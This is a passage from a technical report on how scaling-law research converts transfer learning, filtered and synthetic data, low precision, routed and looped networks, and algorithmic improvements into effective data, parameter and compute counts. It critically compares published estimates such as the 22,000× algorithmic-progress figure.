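If both losses follow power laws, the data equivalent must follow one too. The published exponents are then just ratios, with 0.18 equal to q/p and 0.38 equal to r/p. On this account, the discovery is that fine-tuned models have regular loss curves, and expressing it in characters of Python adds no information.

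A realist can answer that the regularity appeared without a fitted scaling law to restate. Hernandez and colleagues tried to fit the law from Kaplan and colleagues to their from-scratch runs, but the fit was too poor to use. They instead got D_T by interpolating between measured losses, and it still followed a formula with three constants across four orders of magnitude in model size and three in fine-tuning data. The exponent on N was also the same for two different pretraining corpora, which the method did not guarantee. However, the team tried several ways of plotting the data before finding one that gave straight lines, and the formula failed once Python was no longer scarce.

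The regularity therefore looks like a real finding about losses. What the team hoped its constants would measure is more doubtful. They proposed that the exponent on D_F reflects how close two kinds of text are, with smaller values for closer pairs. But in Liew and Kato's law, q is b − c × log D₁, so it falls as pretraining gets longer. Web text would then move closer to code simply because a model had read more of it. (Their runs used billions of target tokens, so the result may not carry over to scarce data.)

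Pretraining can also change the exponent in theoretical models. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) analyses a linear model and finds that a large enough source dataset can make the loss fall at a faster rate as target data grow. Pretraining would then not be equivalent to multiplying the target data by a fixed factor, even in a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

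### Fixed weights for other languages

The best case for a stable exchange rate comes from multilingual training. Longpre and colleagues ran 774 experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. For each target language, they put a weighted sum into the Chinchilla law:

effective data = target tokens + Σ (weight × tokens of another language).

For example, a weight of 0.3 for French would mean that a French token counts as 0.3 of a Spanish one. Repeated tokens in each language also count for less.

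On language mixtures held out of the fit, the weighted law explained 82% of the variance, compared with 66% when all other languages shared one weight and 61% for a Chinchilla law without weights. It explained 89% of the variance among the largest models, which the team had also held out. The weights were constants, so this is good evidence that such a weight can stay accurate when model size changes.

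The weights do depend on the target. The team measured transfer directly by counting how many tokens a model trained half on one language and half on another needed to match a model trained only on the target. How much language A helped B was almost uncorrelated with how much B helped A (−0.11). *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) found a similar asymmetry between types of scan. Choosing the training mix with the measured transfer weights still cut the loss by 51% compared with a version of the same law that ignored transfer. Both results fit the index view, since the weights are useful for planning but are specific to each pair of source and target.

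### Filtered text

In the example from the beginning of the report, a filter doubled the effective amount of data at every scale. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that real filters behave this way. For models trained on different mixtures, a single data exponent explained only 17% of the variance in loss on HumanEval, a programming test. Removing code or mathematics from the training text lowered the exponent, so leaving them out does more harm as the amount of data grows.

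The largest compute factors come from deliberately removing data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports how much less compute a model trained on unfiltered text would need to match the loss on medical text of models trained without medical content. For the largest models, it would need about 30 times less when the filter removed whole documents, and over 7,000 times less when it removed individual tokens. These factors grew with scale. Loss on the text that the filter was meant to keep stayed comparatively low, so no single factor can describe the value of the filtered corpus.

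### Synthetic text

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. They used a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, to rewrite each document 32 times. Adding the rewrites lowered the loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, as much as having 1.48 times the real data would have. Inserting generated explanations into each document raised that multiple to 1.80.

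The rewrites come to about 3.7 billion tokens and replace 96 million real ones, so each rewritten token is worth roughly 0.03 of a real one. Even this may overstate the value drawn from the original 200 million tokens, because Llama had learned from far more text and may have passed on some of that knowledge. Kim and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain the whole gain.

They also found that synthetic text helped more capable models more. Qin and colleagues found the reverse when they extended their formula for the reduced value of repeated tokens to paraphrases. At 20 real tokens per parameter, their constants imply that paraphrasing can add at most 35 times the original text for a model with 30 million parameters, but only 0.7 times for one with 600 million. Extrapolating to 7 billion parameters gives 0.03 times. Their paraphrases came from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, so they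 may have been less useful to a large model than text from Llama. The extrapolation also goes more than tenfold past their largest model, and the errors in their single-pass fit carry over to these estimates.

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, matched models on average accuracy across nine benchmarks instead of on loss. They trained a generator to rephrase documents and turn them into exercises, and updated it to target what the model had not yet learned. Each model had a tenth of the Chinchilla-optimal amount of real text for its size.

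| Parameters | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Compared with plain repetition | Effective per processed token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 48.0 billion | 34.1 billion | 5.2× | 0.71 |
| 1.1 billion | 56.8 billion | 57.4 billion | 3.7× | 1.01 |
| 2 billion | 69.9 billion | 73.9 billion | 3.4× | 1.06 |

In the last two columns, synthetic text loses value as models grow when measured by the multiple, but gains value when measured per processed token. The multiple falls because repetition works better in the larger runs.

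The number of fresh tokens that a training run is worth also depends on the task. The largest model scored 47.3% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, while a model trained on 69.9 billion fresh tokens scored 41.7%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a passage, the largest model scored 53.9% and the other model 56.5%. The same run was therefore worth more than 69.9 billion fresh tokens on CommonsenseQA and fewer on HellaSwag, probably because many of the generated exercises were also questions with answers.

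Counting each synthetic token as a fixed number of web tokens fails even for a single model size and measure of performance. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared mixtures of synthetic and web text in models with 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, so each rephrased token would count as at most one web token. At that rate, no mixture could beat web text alone. Yet mixing in about 30% rephrased text made training 5 to 10 times faster, according to figures that Qin and colleagues cite from the same study.

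## Low-precision, sparse and reused parameters

The value of a token depends on the network that processes it, and the value of a parameter may likewise depend on how the network was trained. A network usually performs like a smaller one if it stores its parameters in few bits or sets many of them to zero, and like a larger one if it holds spare parameters or applies the same ones several times. Researchers have proposed a conversion to an effective parameter count for each case. For low precision and sparsity, they have come closer than anywhere else to measuring the effective amount without a language model.

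### Routed networks as larger dense ones

In 2022, Clark and colleagues based their dense equivalents of routed networks on 168 training runs of 130 billion tokens each. The networks used between 15 million and 1.3 billion parameters on any one token and had up to 512 experts, the alternative versions of each routed layer. Apart from a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts, the fitted law is

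log L = a log N + b log E + c × log N × log E + d,

where N is the number of parameters in use on each token and E, in this formula and the next, is the number of experts. Solving for the dense network (E = 1) of equal loss gives

N′ = N^(1 + (c/a) log E) × E^(b/a).

A network that uses 110 million parameters per token and has 32 experts counts as 370 million, or 3.4 times its size. The constants a and c have opposite signs, so the exponent on N is below 1 and the benefit shrinks as networks grow. With the best of the three routing methods, a network ten times larger with the same number of experts has an effective count only seven times larger, or 2.4 times its actual size. The law implies that routing stops helping beyond 937 billion parameters for that method and about 85 billion for the other two. These limits are very uncertain, because changing b by 0.01 can move them by orders of magnitude.

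Clark and colleagues stressed that their numbers hold only for 130 billion training tokens. Later laws for routed networks include the amount of training data, and let the number of experts change the data term as well as the parameter term. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi at Meta fitted such a law in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026). If their constants take parameters and tokens in billions, as the size of the losses suggests, a network with 150 million non-embedding parameters in use and eight experts for every one in use is equivalent to a dense network with 485 million parameters after 100 billion training tokens, and 540 million after 500 billion. A routed network's dense equivalent therefore depends on the amount of training data, even on one test text.

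A simpler conversion is also in use. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), in *The qs Inequality*, define a quality-equivalence factor q, the number of times larger a dense network must be than the active part of a routed one to match its quality. They start from the law of Kaplan and colleagues, in which the whole loss is proportional to N^−0.076. In an earlier study, a routed network with 1.3 billion active parameters had a loss of 2.12, and a dense one of that size had 2.34. Therefore

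q = (2.34/2.12)^(1/0.076) ≈ 3.7.

For a pair with 350 million active parameters and losses of 2.29 and 2.60, q is 5.3.

This law has no irreducible loss term. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena write that including one would only rescale q, but the rescaling can be large. Under the published Chinchilla constants, lowering the loss of a dense network with 1.3 billion parameters by 0.22 nats takes 28 times as many parameters, and lowering the loss of the smaller network by 0.31 nats takes 16 times as many. Those constants were fitted on different text, so 28 isn't a better estimate than 3.7. Still, the choice of law changes the estimate for the larger network almost eightfold and reverses which of the two networks gained more from routing.

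### A factor for each number format

For low precision, Kumar and colleagues multiply N by a factor that approaches 1 as the number of bits, P, increases:

N′ = N × (1 − e^(n − P/γ)).

The constants for the parameters themselves are γ = 2.67 and n = 0.30, which give a factor of 0.93 at 8 bits, 0.70 at 4 bits and 0.56 at 3 bits. The law has two further factors of the same form, one for rounding activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes) and one for rounding the cache that stores results for earlier tokens. With everything in 8 bits, the three factors multiply to 0.83. With everything in 4 bits, they multiply to 0.19, so a network trained entirely in 4 bits would need about five times the parameters to make up for it.

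The choice to discount only parameters was partly a matter of taste. On held-out runs, a discount on parameters explained 82% of the variance, a discount on data explained 74%, and separate discounts on both explained 84% but needed another constant. Kumar and colleagues kept the discount on parameters because it was simpler and easier to interpret. They also calculated each run's effective parameter count from its loss, and the results lay along the same saturating curve. That calculation used the fitted values of A and α, so the check was not independent of the scaling law.

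The law put the best precision for training at 7 to 8 bits, and results from a few larger networks, with up to 1.6 billion parameters, roughly matched this. *QuEST* (2025) has since reported a lower figure, with the best trade-off at around 4 bits. Its method trains stably with parameters and activations of as little as 1 bit.

Later work has kept the saturating form more than its constants. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) still uses the form, with P as the average number of bits per parameter, including the bits for scale factors stored alongside the parameters. The form doesn't always fit floating-point formats, which give some bits to the size of a number and the rest to its digits. Kumar and colleagues found that it worked for 140 floating-point runs, but a later study by Sun and colleagues found the fit poor and added more terms.

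*QuEST* uses a more permissive law, proposed by Frantar, Evci and colleagues in 2025:

L = E + A/(N × eff)^α + B/D^β.

Here eff is an effective parameter multiplier. Frantar and colleagues fit it separately for each type of compression, so 4-bit rounding, 3-bit rounding and setting half the parameters to zero each have their own value. The multiplier can still fail, because the same value has to fit networks of every size. But the law can't predict anything about a format until someone has trained a network with it.

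### Capacity measured on random numbers

Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, try to predict the multiplier from the format itself. Their procedure is:

1. Draw random numbers from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with variance 1.
2. Store them in the compressed format, which may round them or set some to zero.
3. Calculate the mean squared difference between the stored numbers and the originals.
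4. Convert that error into a multiplier, ρ, which the team calls the capacity of the format.

The conversion is

ρ = ρ_max × tanh(F × b)^G, with b = log(error)/log(1/4).

The quantity b is the number of bits per number that an ideal code would need to match the format's error. Each extra bit in an ideal code cuts the error to a quarter. A 1-bit format that keeps only the sign of each number has an error of at least 0.36, so its b is at most 0.73. A 4-bit format with sixteen evenly spaced values can get the error down to about 0.0115, which gives a b of 3.2.

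The first three steps involve no network, no text and no scaling law, so this is a genuine attempt at independent measurement. The last step is less independent because the team fits ρ_max, F and G to the losses of trained networks. They fit these separately for each type of compression, such as rounding to whole-number levels or setting parameters to zero.

Panferov and colleagues tested the method on about 250 runs, with networks of 30 to 200 million parameters. For low-precision networks, its fitting error was 0.0021, compared with 0.0019 for separately fitted multipliers and 0.0045 for the saturating factor of Kumar and colleagues. For sparse networks, in which many parameters are zero, its error was 0.00047, compared with 0.00042 for separately fitted multipliers.

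Those figures are less impressive than they look, because the Gaussian error always falls as the number of bits rises. Any smooth curve against the error is therefore also a smooth curve against the number of bits, so a good fit to one family of formats doesn't show that the error itself matters. The exact curve is also uncertain, because a logistic function fitted the sparse networks almost as well. The team also compared several distributions of random numbers and chose the Gaussian because it fitted best.

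Better evidence comes from cases where formats differ in more than bit count. Panferov and colleagues replaced rounding with random noise of the same size. The multipliers predicted this way matched those of networks trained with real rounding almost perfectly. They also ranked integer and floating-point formats by Gaussian error, and the ranking closely followed the losses of networks trained in those formats. Based on this error, a 4-bit floating-point format would be no better than 4-bit integers.

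Other results in the same study show that the Gaussian error isn't enough to fix the capacity:

- Formats that keep a few extreme values at full precision had a worse capacity for their error than formats that don't.
- With an older training method, capacity levelled off below 1 even at high precision, while with the method from *QuEST* it reached 1.
- For sparse networks, changing which parameters receive updates during training raised capacity by more than 20% in some cases, with the same share of parameters at zero.

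In the training results, capacity changed while the format stayed the same. This contradicts the claim by Panferov and colleagues that capacity is an intrinsic property of the format, independent of the model and the task. A more defensible claim is that the error limits the capacity a format can reach, and that better training methods get closer to the limit. The effective parameter count of a particular network would then measure the format and the training method together.

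Theory so far supports only part of this. Panferov and colleagues prove an upper bound on how steep the loss surface can still be after training with Adam, the usual optimiser. The bound contains N multiplied by the average compression error during training, which gives a reason to expect that error to matter, but it doesn't imply the formula for ρ or determine the final loss. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) begins a theory for simple linear models and describes the current understanding of low-precision scaling as mostly empirical.

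### Combined compressions

If parameters really have a capacity, we should be able to predict the combined effect of two compressions that each reduce it. Kumar and colleagues tested this for precision by estimating the three constants γ from runs in which only one part of the network was in low precision, then predicting the results of runs in which several parts were. The predictions were about as accurate as those from constants fitted directly to those runs.

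Panferov and colleagues extended the test to sparsity. They compared the fitted capacity of a sparse 4-bit network with the product of the capacities of a dense 4-bit network and a sparse full-precision network. They made the same comparison for sparse parameters combined with sparse activations, and for sparse low-precision parameters combined with low-precision activations. The products were usually within about 0.01 of the fitted capacity. For a network with 1 billion parameters and a capacity of 0.7, an error of 0.01 changes the Chinchilla loss by only about 0.002 nats.

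The rule failed at 2 bits. Capacity there was around 0.1 or less, so even a small absolute error was a large share of it. Panferov and colleagues attribute the failure to the optimiser, which works poorly under such extreme compression.

This is one of the better results for the view that effective units measure something real, but it is fairly narrow. The experiments compressed only the network, so they don't show whether a discount for precision would combine with one for repeated text.

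### Three ways to count a loop

A looped network passes its input through the same block of layers several times. This adds computation but no stored parameters, so researchers must decide how many parameters each extra pass is worth. Chen and colleagues compared three rules for this. In each, R is the number of passes and the effective parameter count is N plus some multiple of the parameters in the looped block. They fitted each rule to part of their data and predicted the loss of runs they had left out. The table shows the typical prediction error for dense looped networks.

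| Multiple of the looped block added to N | 16 passes, after fitting up to 8 | Larger networks | More training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| R − 1 | 0.257 | 0.111 | 0.088 |
| R^φ − 1 | 0.031 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| κ₁ × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/κ₂)) | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.005 |

The first rule counts every pass as a fresh copy of the block. Chen and colleagues attribute it to a 2026 law called Parcae, and the second rule to another 2026 law called Iso-Depth. The third rule is their own. It has more adjustable constants than the others, which would give it an unfair advantage on the runs used for fitting, but the errors here were measured on other runs.

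The constants from the final fit suggest that looping adds little by this measure. In a dense network, a second pass is worth 0.19 of the looped block, although it takes as much computation as a whole new block. No number of passes is worth more than 0.37 of the block, but that ceiling comes from the formula, and the longest test had only 16 passes. In a routed network that uses only a fifth of its parameters on each token, the ceiling rises to 0.62.

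Chen and colleagues think routed networks gain more from looping than dense ones because a token can go to different experts on each pass. To check this, they counted the distinct experts each token reached. In a network with eight experts for every one in use, a token reached 1.21 times as many after two passes as after one, and 1.70 times as many after eight. This ratio is measured independently of the loss, but it can't be the effective amount, because it stays at 1 in a dense network, where looping still helps.

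### The effect of longer training

Panferov and colleagues trained every network on 100 tokens per parameter, so the capacities they report are untested at other ratios. Kumar and colleagues varied the data more, from 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, and a single discount for training precision fit fairly well across that range. Separate discounts on parameters and data fit slightly better, which suggests that the effective parameter count may depend somewhat on training length.

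The dependence is much clearer if a team trains a network at high precision and rounds its parameters afterwards. Kumar and colleagues found that rounding raises the loss by an amount roughly proportional to

D^0.51/N^0.34.

Suppose rounding a network with 100 million parameters raises its loss by 0.05 nats. With their constants, the rounded network counts as having 81 million parameters. If it had trained on ten times as much text, rounding would raise its loss by 0.16 nats and it would count as having 55 million. Eventually the loss added by rounding grows faster than training reduces the unrounded network's loss, so further training makes the rounded network worse. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) cites a similar finding by Ouyang and colleagues, that rounding to few bits hurts fully trained networks much more than undertrained ones.

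Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the parameters, so the same disturbance destroys more of it. If so, the number of bits a parameter needs depends on what the network has learned. Muennighoff and colleagues discount excess parameters to address a different problem, in which a network is too large for the text it is trained on.

The effective size of a routed network can depend on its learning-rate schedule as well as the number of training tokens. Clark and colleagues trained small routed networks for three different lengths of time and compared them after the same number of tokens. The benefit of extra experts differed according to how far each network had progressed through its schedule. An effective parameter count for a routed network should therefore be reported with both the schedule and the number of tokens.

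### Does a network of effective size N′ behave like a real one?

One result favours the comparison. Kumar and colleagues trained networks at various precisions and then rounded their parameters further. Their formula for the resulting increase in loss fitted substantially better with the effective parameter count than with the actual one. The effective count came from the loss at the end of training, yet it helped to explain how the networks responded to the later rounding. However, the formula needed extra constants, and the team measured only loss on text and ran no benchmarks.

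For routed networks, the effective parameter count also depends on the text used to measure it. The network that counted as 370 million parameters on Clark and colleagues' main test text counted as 284 million on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and 535 million on the Pile, a large, mixed text collection. The effective count also grew with network size at different rates on different texts, so no fixed correction would convert one figure into another.

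Knowledge and reasoning can diverge in the same way. Chen and colleagues trained a looped network with 0.3 billion active parameters and 1.3 billion in total, with about as much compute as they used for an ordinary routed network with 0.6 billion active and 2.9 billion in total. The table gives both networks' scores, with the looped network making four passes.

| Test | Looped, 1.3 billion in total | Not looped, 2.9 billion in total |
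|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 31.5 | 29.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 41.5 | 42.9 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 27.1 | 39.8 |

The law's constants imply that four passes should add roughly 40% to the looped network's active count, excluding embeddings, which leaves it far smaller than its rival. It performs like a network twice its size on the two reasoning tests but falls well behind on the factual tests. This is probably because facts take up stored parameters, while extra passes mainly help a network to use what it has stored. Clark and colleagues cite a result consistent with this, in which a routed network, with many more stored parameters than it uses at once, gained more on TriviaQA than on a set of language-understanding tasks. However, the larger network in the table was also trained on about twice as much text, which may account for some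 of its lead on facts.

A model's effective parameter count doesn't determine how much memory it uses. Under Kumar and colleagues' law, a network with 1 billion parameters stored in 4 bits has 700 million effective parameters, and it takes up about 0.5 gigabytes. A network with 700 million parameters stored in 16 bits takes up 1.4 gigabytes. Routing instead raises memory use relative to the effective count, because a server has to hold every expert in memory even though each token uses only a few.

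The cost of running a routed network can differ even more from that of its dense equivalent. Servers generate text for many users at once, so they can use the parameters they read from memory for a whole batch of tokens. A routed network splits the batch among its experts. With 128 experts and one expert per token, the server reads each expert's parameters for an average of only two tokens in a batch of 256. The experts also take up memory that could hold more users' text, which makes the batch smaller.

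Adhinarayanan and Jayasena modelled these effects for several published networks. They calculated that a dense network equal in quality to DeepSeek-V3, a large routed model, would generate text 4.5 times as fast at a context of 128,000 tokens. Their results are calculated rather than timed on real servers, and they depend on the conversion from loss to size.

In the simplest version of their argument, the routed network reads 1/(qs) times as much parameter data per token as its dense equivalent, where s is the share of experts in use. With one expert in 128 in use, the ratio is about 35 if q is 3.7, and about 4.5 if q is 28, the value the Chinchilla constants give for the same losses. The routed network is at a disadvantage either way, but the size of the disadvantage depends mostly on which scaling law is used to convert its loss into parameters.

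## Algorithmic progress counted as extra compute

The discounts on tokens and parameters each correct for one departure from standard training. Effective compute covers nearly everything else, including new architectures, optimisers and collections of text. Many claims about how fast AI software improves are based on this unit, often as a single rate such as threefold a year. Recent experiments show that the same sequence of models can yield very different rates, depending on the reference model.

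### From a fixed target to a fitted trend

Danny Hernandez, later first author of *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, and Tom Brown made the AlexNet calculation in 2020. They re-implemented popular open-source networks and compared how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The compute needed fell 44-fold over seven years, halving every 15 or 16 months. They also found that in 2017 a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute, which is a halving about every six months.

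These comparisons don't need a scaling law, because researchers fix a target performance and measure how much compute each network takes to reach it. But they describe just one level of performance, and by 2019 matching AlexNet took only a small training run.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2022) fitted a statistical model inspired by scaling laws to published image-recognition results. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months, and that algorithms and hardware contributed about equally to progress. Fitting a law lets researchers include models that never reached a common performance target, but the estimated gain then depends on the form of the law.

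### An exponential in the calendar year

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. They multiplied N and D in the Chinchilla law by exponentials in the date:

L = E + A/(N × e^(g_N × t))^α + B/(D × e^(g_D × t))^β.

Here t is the number of years since a reference year, and g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. An effective amount with growth rate g doubles every (ln 2)/g years. Since compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 8 months, effective compute would double every 6 months.

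Adding the rates gives the right compute multiplier if every lab splits its budget between parameters and tokens in the best way for its own algorithms. Suppose a new algorithm makes each token worth m old ones. A lab with C operations can choose any number of parameters N and training tokens D with N × D = C/6, so the product of its parameters and effective tokens is mC/6. It therefore has the same options as a lab with the old algorithm and m times the compute.

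The multiplier is smaller for a run with a different split between parameters and data. Suppose a network with 1 billion parameters is trained on 20 billion tokens, and a new algorithm makes each token as useful as 100 were before. Under the published Chinchilla constants, the old algorithm could reach the same loss with about 40 times the compute, by training a larger network on far fewer than 2 trillion tokens. This matters because Ho and colleagues' fit attributes almost all of the progress to data. When they compared pairs of models, the share due to better use of parameters was almost always zero.

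They collected over 400 language models tested on three standard texts: two sets of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper prose. They had the necessary facts for 231 of the models, and the main analysis used at most three from any one paper. They compared 15 versions of the law. The version they preferred has the same exponents and rates of progress for all three texts, but separate values of A and B for each. It leaves out irreducible loss because they couldn't estimate it from the data. This version explained about 91% of the variance in held-out results.

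In this version, better algorithms alone doubled effective compute every 6.1 months, with a 90% interval from 3.3 to 11.3 months. Pooling the versions gave a doubling time of 7.5 months, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 22.5 months.

These differences compound. From 2014 to 2023, a doubling every 7.5 months gives a total gain of about 22,000×, which became the best-known result. A doubling every 6.1 months gives about 210,000×, and one every 22.5 months gives 28×. Ho and colleagues cautioned that no comparison in their data showed a gain of even 10,000×.

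The estimates are noisy partly because loss falls slowly with compute. The team's separate term for the transformer lowered the reducible loss by only 5.4%, but for a run of 10^25 operations that was equivalent to using 9.6 times the compute. At this rate, a 1% error in a loss shifts the equivalent compute by about half. Errors of this size are likely because published models differ in how they split text into tokens and how their developers ran the tests.

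Because neither exponential contains N or D, the form also assumes that the methods of 2023 improve a network of 1 million parameters by the same factor as one of 100 billion. This is a strong assumption, and Ho and colleagues doubted it. Some recent methods may do little for small networks, and older designs can be more efficient than transformers at small sizes. They also cautioned that their results don't show that modern methods would let a very small model match a very large one.

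Historical data can hardly test the assumption, because training runs grew exponentially over the same period. Suppose compute grew as C = C₀ × e^(kt), and that the multiplier for some improvement is C^p. Then

C^p = C₀^p × e^(pkt),

which is also an exponential in the calendar year. A single invention whose value rises with compute would therefore look like a steady stream of inventions.

### Looking for the 22,000×

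*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests this with new training runs. It first replaces the single multiplier with a function f, defined so that a new algorithm with compute C/f(C) performs as well as an old one with compute C. The usual compute multiplier is the value of f at one level of compute, and it holds at every level only if f is constant.

The team started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one part at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. For each change, they measured how much it changed the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

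| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Optimiser: from plain gradient descent with momentum to AdamW | 1.87 |
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Position of each token: from fixed waves to rotary encoding | 1.44 |
| Activation function: from GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| Simpler rescaling formula | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

Gains of this size can't easily multiply to 22,000×, and they are smaller in combination. The team built a "retro" transformer that undid four of the improvements: the activation function, the rescaling, the position encoding and the schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a difference of 3.43×, but the measured difference was 1.33× when comparing fitted scaling curves and 2.7× when comparing individual training curves. The choice of method therefore changes the estimate by a factor of about two, which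 is about as large as the effect of the improvements.

For changes that were hard to test, the team relied on other publications. It estimated the efficiency gain from routed networks at 2× or less and left out tokenisers, although an inefficient one can add 68% to training compute. Papers that introduced a method tended to report larger gains than later comparisons did. Together, the experiments and the literature accounted for a gain of less than 100×.

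### Gains that grow with compute

The team found the missing factor when it varied the size of the runs. It compared transformers with LSTMs, recurrent networks that read text one token at a time and were the standard design before 2017. It trained both on C4, using transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 11 million. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 6.28 times as much compute as the modern transformer (7.9 times in the revised calculation cited earlier), and to reach 4.4 it needed 26 times as much.

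The gap widens because the exponents given earlier, 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers, make the multiplier grow as about C^0.39. The retro transformer's exponent is 0.089, which the team treats as equal to the modern one. Taken literally, that small difference would raise the modern transformer's multiplier over the retro one by a factor of 1.9 as compute grows a millionfold.

The second scale-dependent change is a new rule for dividing a compute budget C between parameters and training tokens. Under the rule from Kaplan and colleagues, parameters grow as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, while under the Chinchilla rule both grow at nearly the same rate. To estimate the gain from switching, the team assumed the published Chinchilla law was true and calculated the loss a lab would reach with the older rule. They then solved for the compute needed to reach that loss with the best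 split.

Their formula gives a gain of 2.6× at 10^16 operations, almost nothing at 10^19, where the two rules happen to agree, and 9.4× at 2 × 10^23. These gains come entirely from inverting the law, without any training runs, and they depend on the law's constants. The constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give a gain of only about 4.8× at 2 × 10^23.

Combining the measured, published and calculated gains, the team accounted for a total gain of 6,930× between 2012 and 2023. The two scale-dependent changes contribute 2,700×, or 89% of the total; because gains multiply, these shares are calculated on logarithms. Extending the calculation to 2025, with a frontier run of 2 × 10^23 operations, raises the total to 21,400×. Replacing LSTMs with transformers that still follow Kaplan's rule contributes 846×, and the new balance contributes nearly 10×. Together these two changes make up 91% of the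 total, and everything else contributes about 2.5×.

The team compared 6,930× with 22,000× and found a gap of only 3.2×, which better data or many small innovations might explain. But the 6,930× covers the eleven years from 2012, while Ho and colleagues calculated the 22,000× for the nine years from 2014. At the 2.83× a year that the team quotes from Ho and colleagues, eleven years would give about 93,000×, which makes the gap about 13×.

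The widening is more trustworthy than the totals. The largest transformer took roughly 2 × 10^17 operations, so calculating the 2025 figure means extending the curves a millionfold. A revised appendix puts the total for 2023 at 3,360× and tests how much it depends on the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents. If that difference is 25% smaller or larger, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860× when the curves keep their measured losses at 10^16 operations. If the coefficients stay fixed instead, it ranges from 17× to 2.16 million×. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress in these calculations.

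Tuning is another weakness of the comparison. The team at first trained its LSTMs with dropout, a form of regularisation that randomly switches off parts of a network. Removing it lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the team's LSTM curve, extended slightly below its fitted range, achieving the same reduction would take about eight times the compute. That factor is larger than the whole measured gap between LSTMs and transformers at a loss of 5.3. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for large transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, so some of the difference in slope could come from uneven tuning.

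### One history, two rates of growth

In a hypothetical series of modern routed transformers, the models differ only in size, and compute grows about 4.2-fold a year, as it did at the frontier. The algorithm never improves, but the compute multiplier still grows by about 63% a year if the reference model is an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as the runs get larger. If the reference is an ordinary dense transformer, the multiplier stays at 2×. If it is a transformer that follows Kaplan's rule, the multiplier's growth rate changes with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that fast measured progress against a fixed algorithm does not guarantee progress over current models.

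A realist can't describe the transformer as having a certain efficiency, the way an engine has a certain fuel consumption. But the two loss curves are reproducible, so two labs that measured them carefully should get the same function f. Each number derived from f is correct for its reference model and scale. The demonstration rules out a rate of algorithmic progress that needs no reference model.

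Statisticians limit this kind of dependence in price indices by updating the weights every year. Davidson (2026) makes a similar argument about effective compute in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* He wants to know how much progress would continue if compute stopped growing. A comparison with LSTMs would greatly overstate that amount, but he suspects that AI companies compare each new model with their own algorithms from a few months or a year earlier.

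He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. According to the scaling curve for the 2025 algorithms, matching the newer model would take 10^26 operations, so the gain is about 3.3×. Part of that gain comes from the larger run, so the company should also train a model with the 2026 algorithms on only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5×.

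The measured exponents suggest that yearly updating does keep this bias modest. The gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers depends strongly on scale, with a multiplier that grows with compute C as C^0.39, but even then, tripling the compute inflates the gain by a factor of only about 1.5. A millionfold increase in compute would inflate it more than 200-fold.

Updating the reference also changes what the total means. Between 10^19 and 2 × 10^23 operations, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 47-fold. That growth counts as algorithmic progress if the reference remains the LSTM, but as compute if the index switched to the transformer at 10^19. The first total measures how much compute an LSTM would need today, while the second measures how much compute each year's methods saved over the previous year's. Davidson calls on companies to publish the comparisons at constant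 compute, which would show how much the two totals differ in practice.

Another critic, Parker Whitfill, argued in a 2025 note that historical estimates of algorithmic progress suffer from selection bias, because the models with better algorithms also tended to have more compute. Correcting for this may make the estimates ten times smaller.

A forum reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, argues that there are large gains outside the usual lists of inventions. It credits the newer optimiser Muon alone with a gain of about 2×. It also compares model families on HellaSwag, where Gopher, from 2021, matches the scores of Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, with roughly a tenth of the compute. Gopher did so despite following Kaplan's less efficient balance between parameters and data, and none of the three used text aimed at the benchmark or written by a stronger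 model.

This is only one benchmark, but the oldest recipe did best on it, which is evidence against any law in which efficiency rises with the calendar year. The result also suggests that a list of architectures and optimisers leaves out something important, and the training text is an obvious candidate.

### Model recipes against training text

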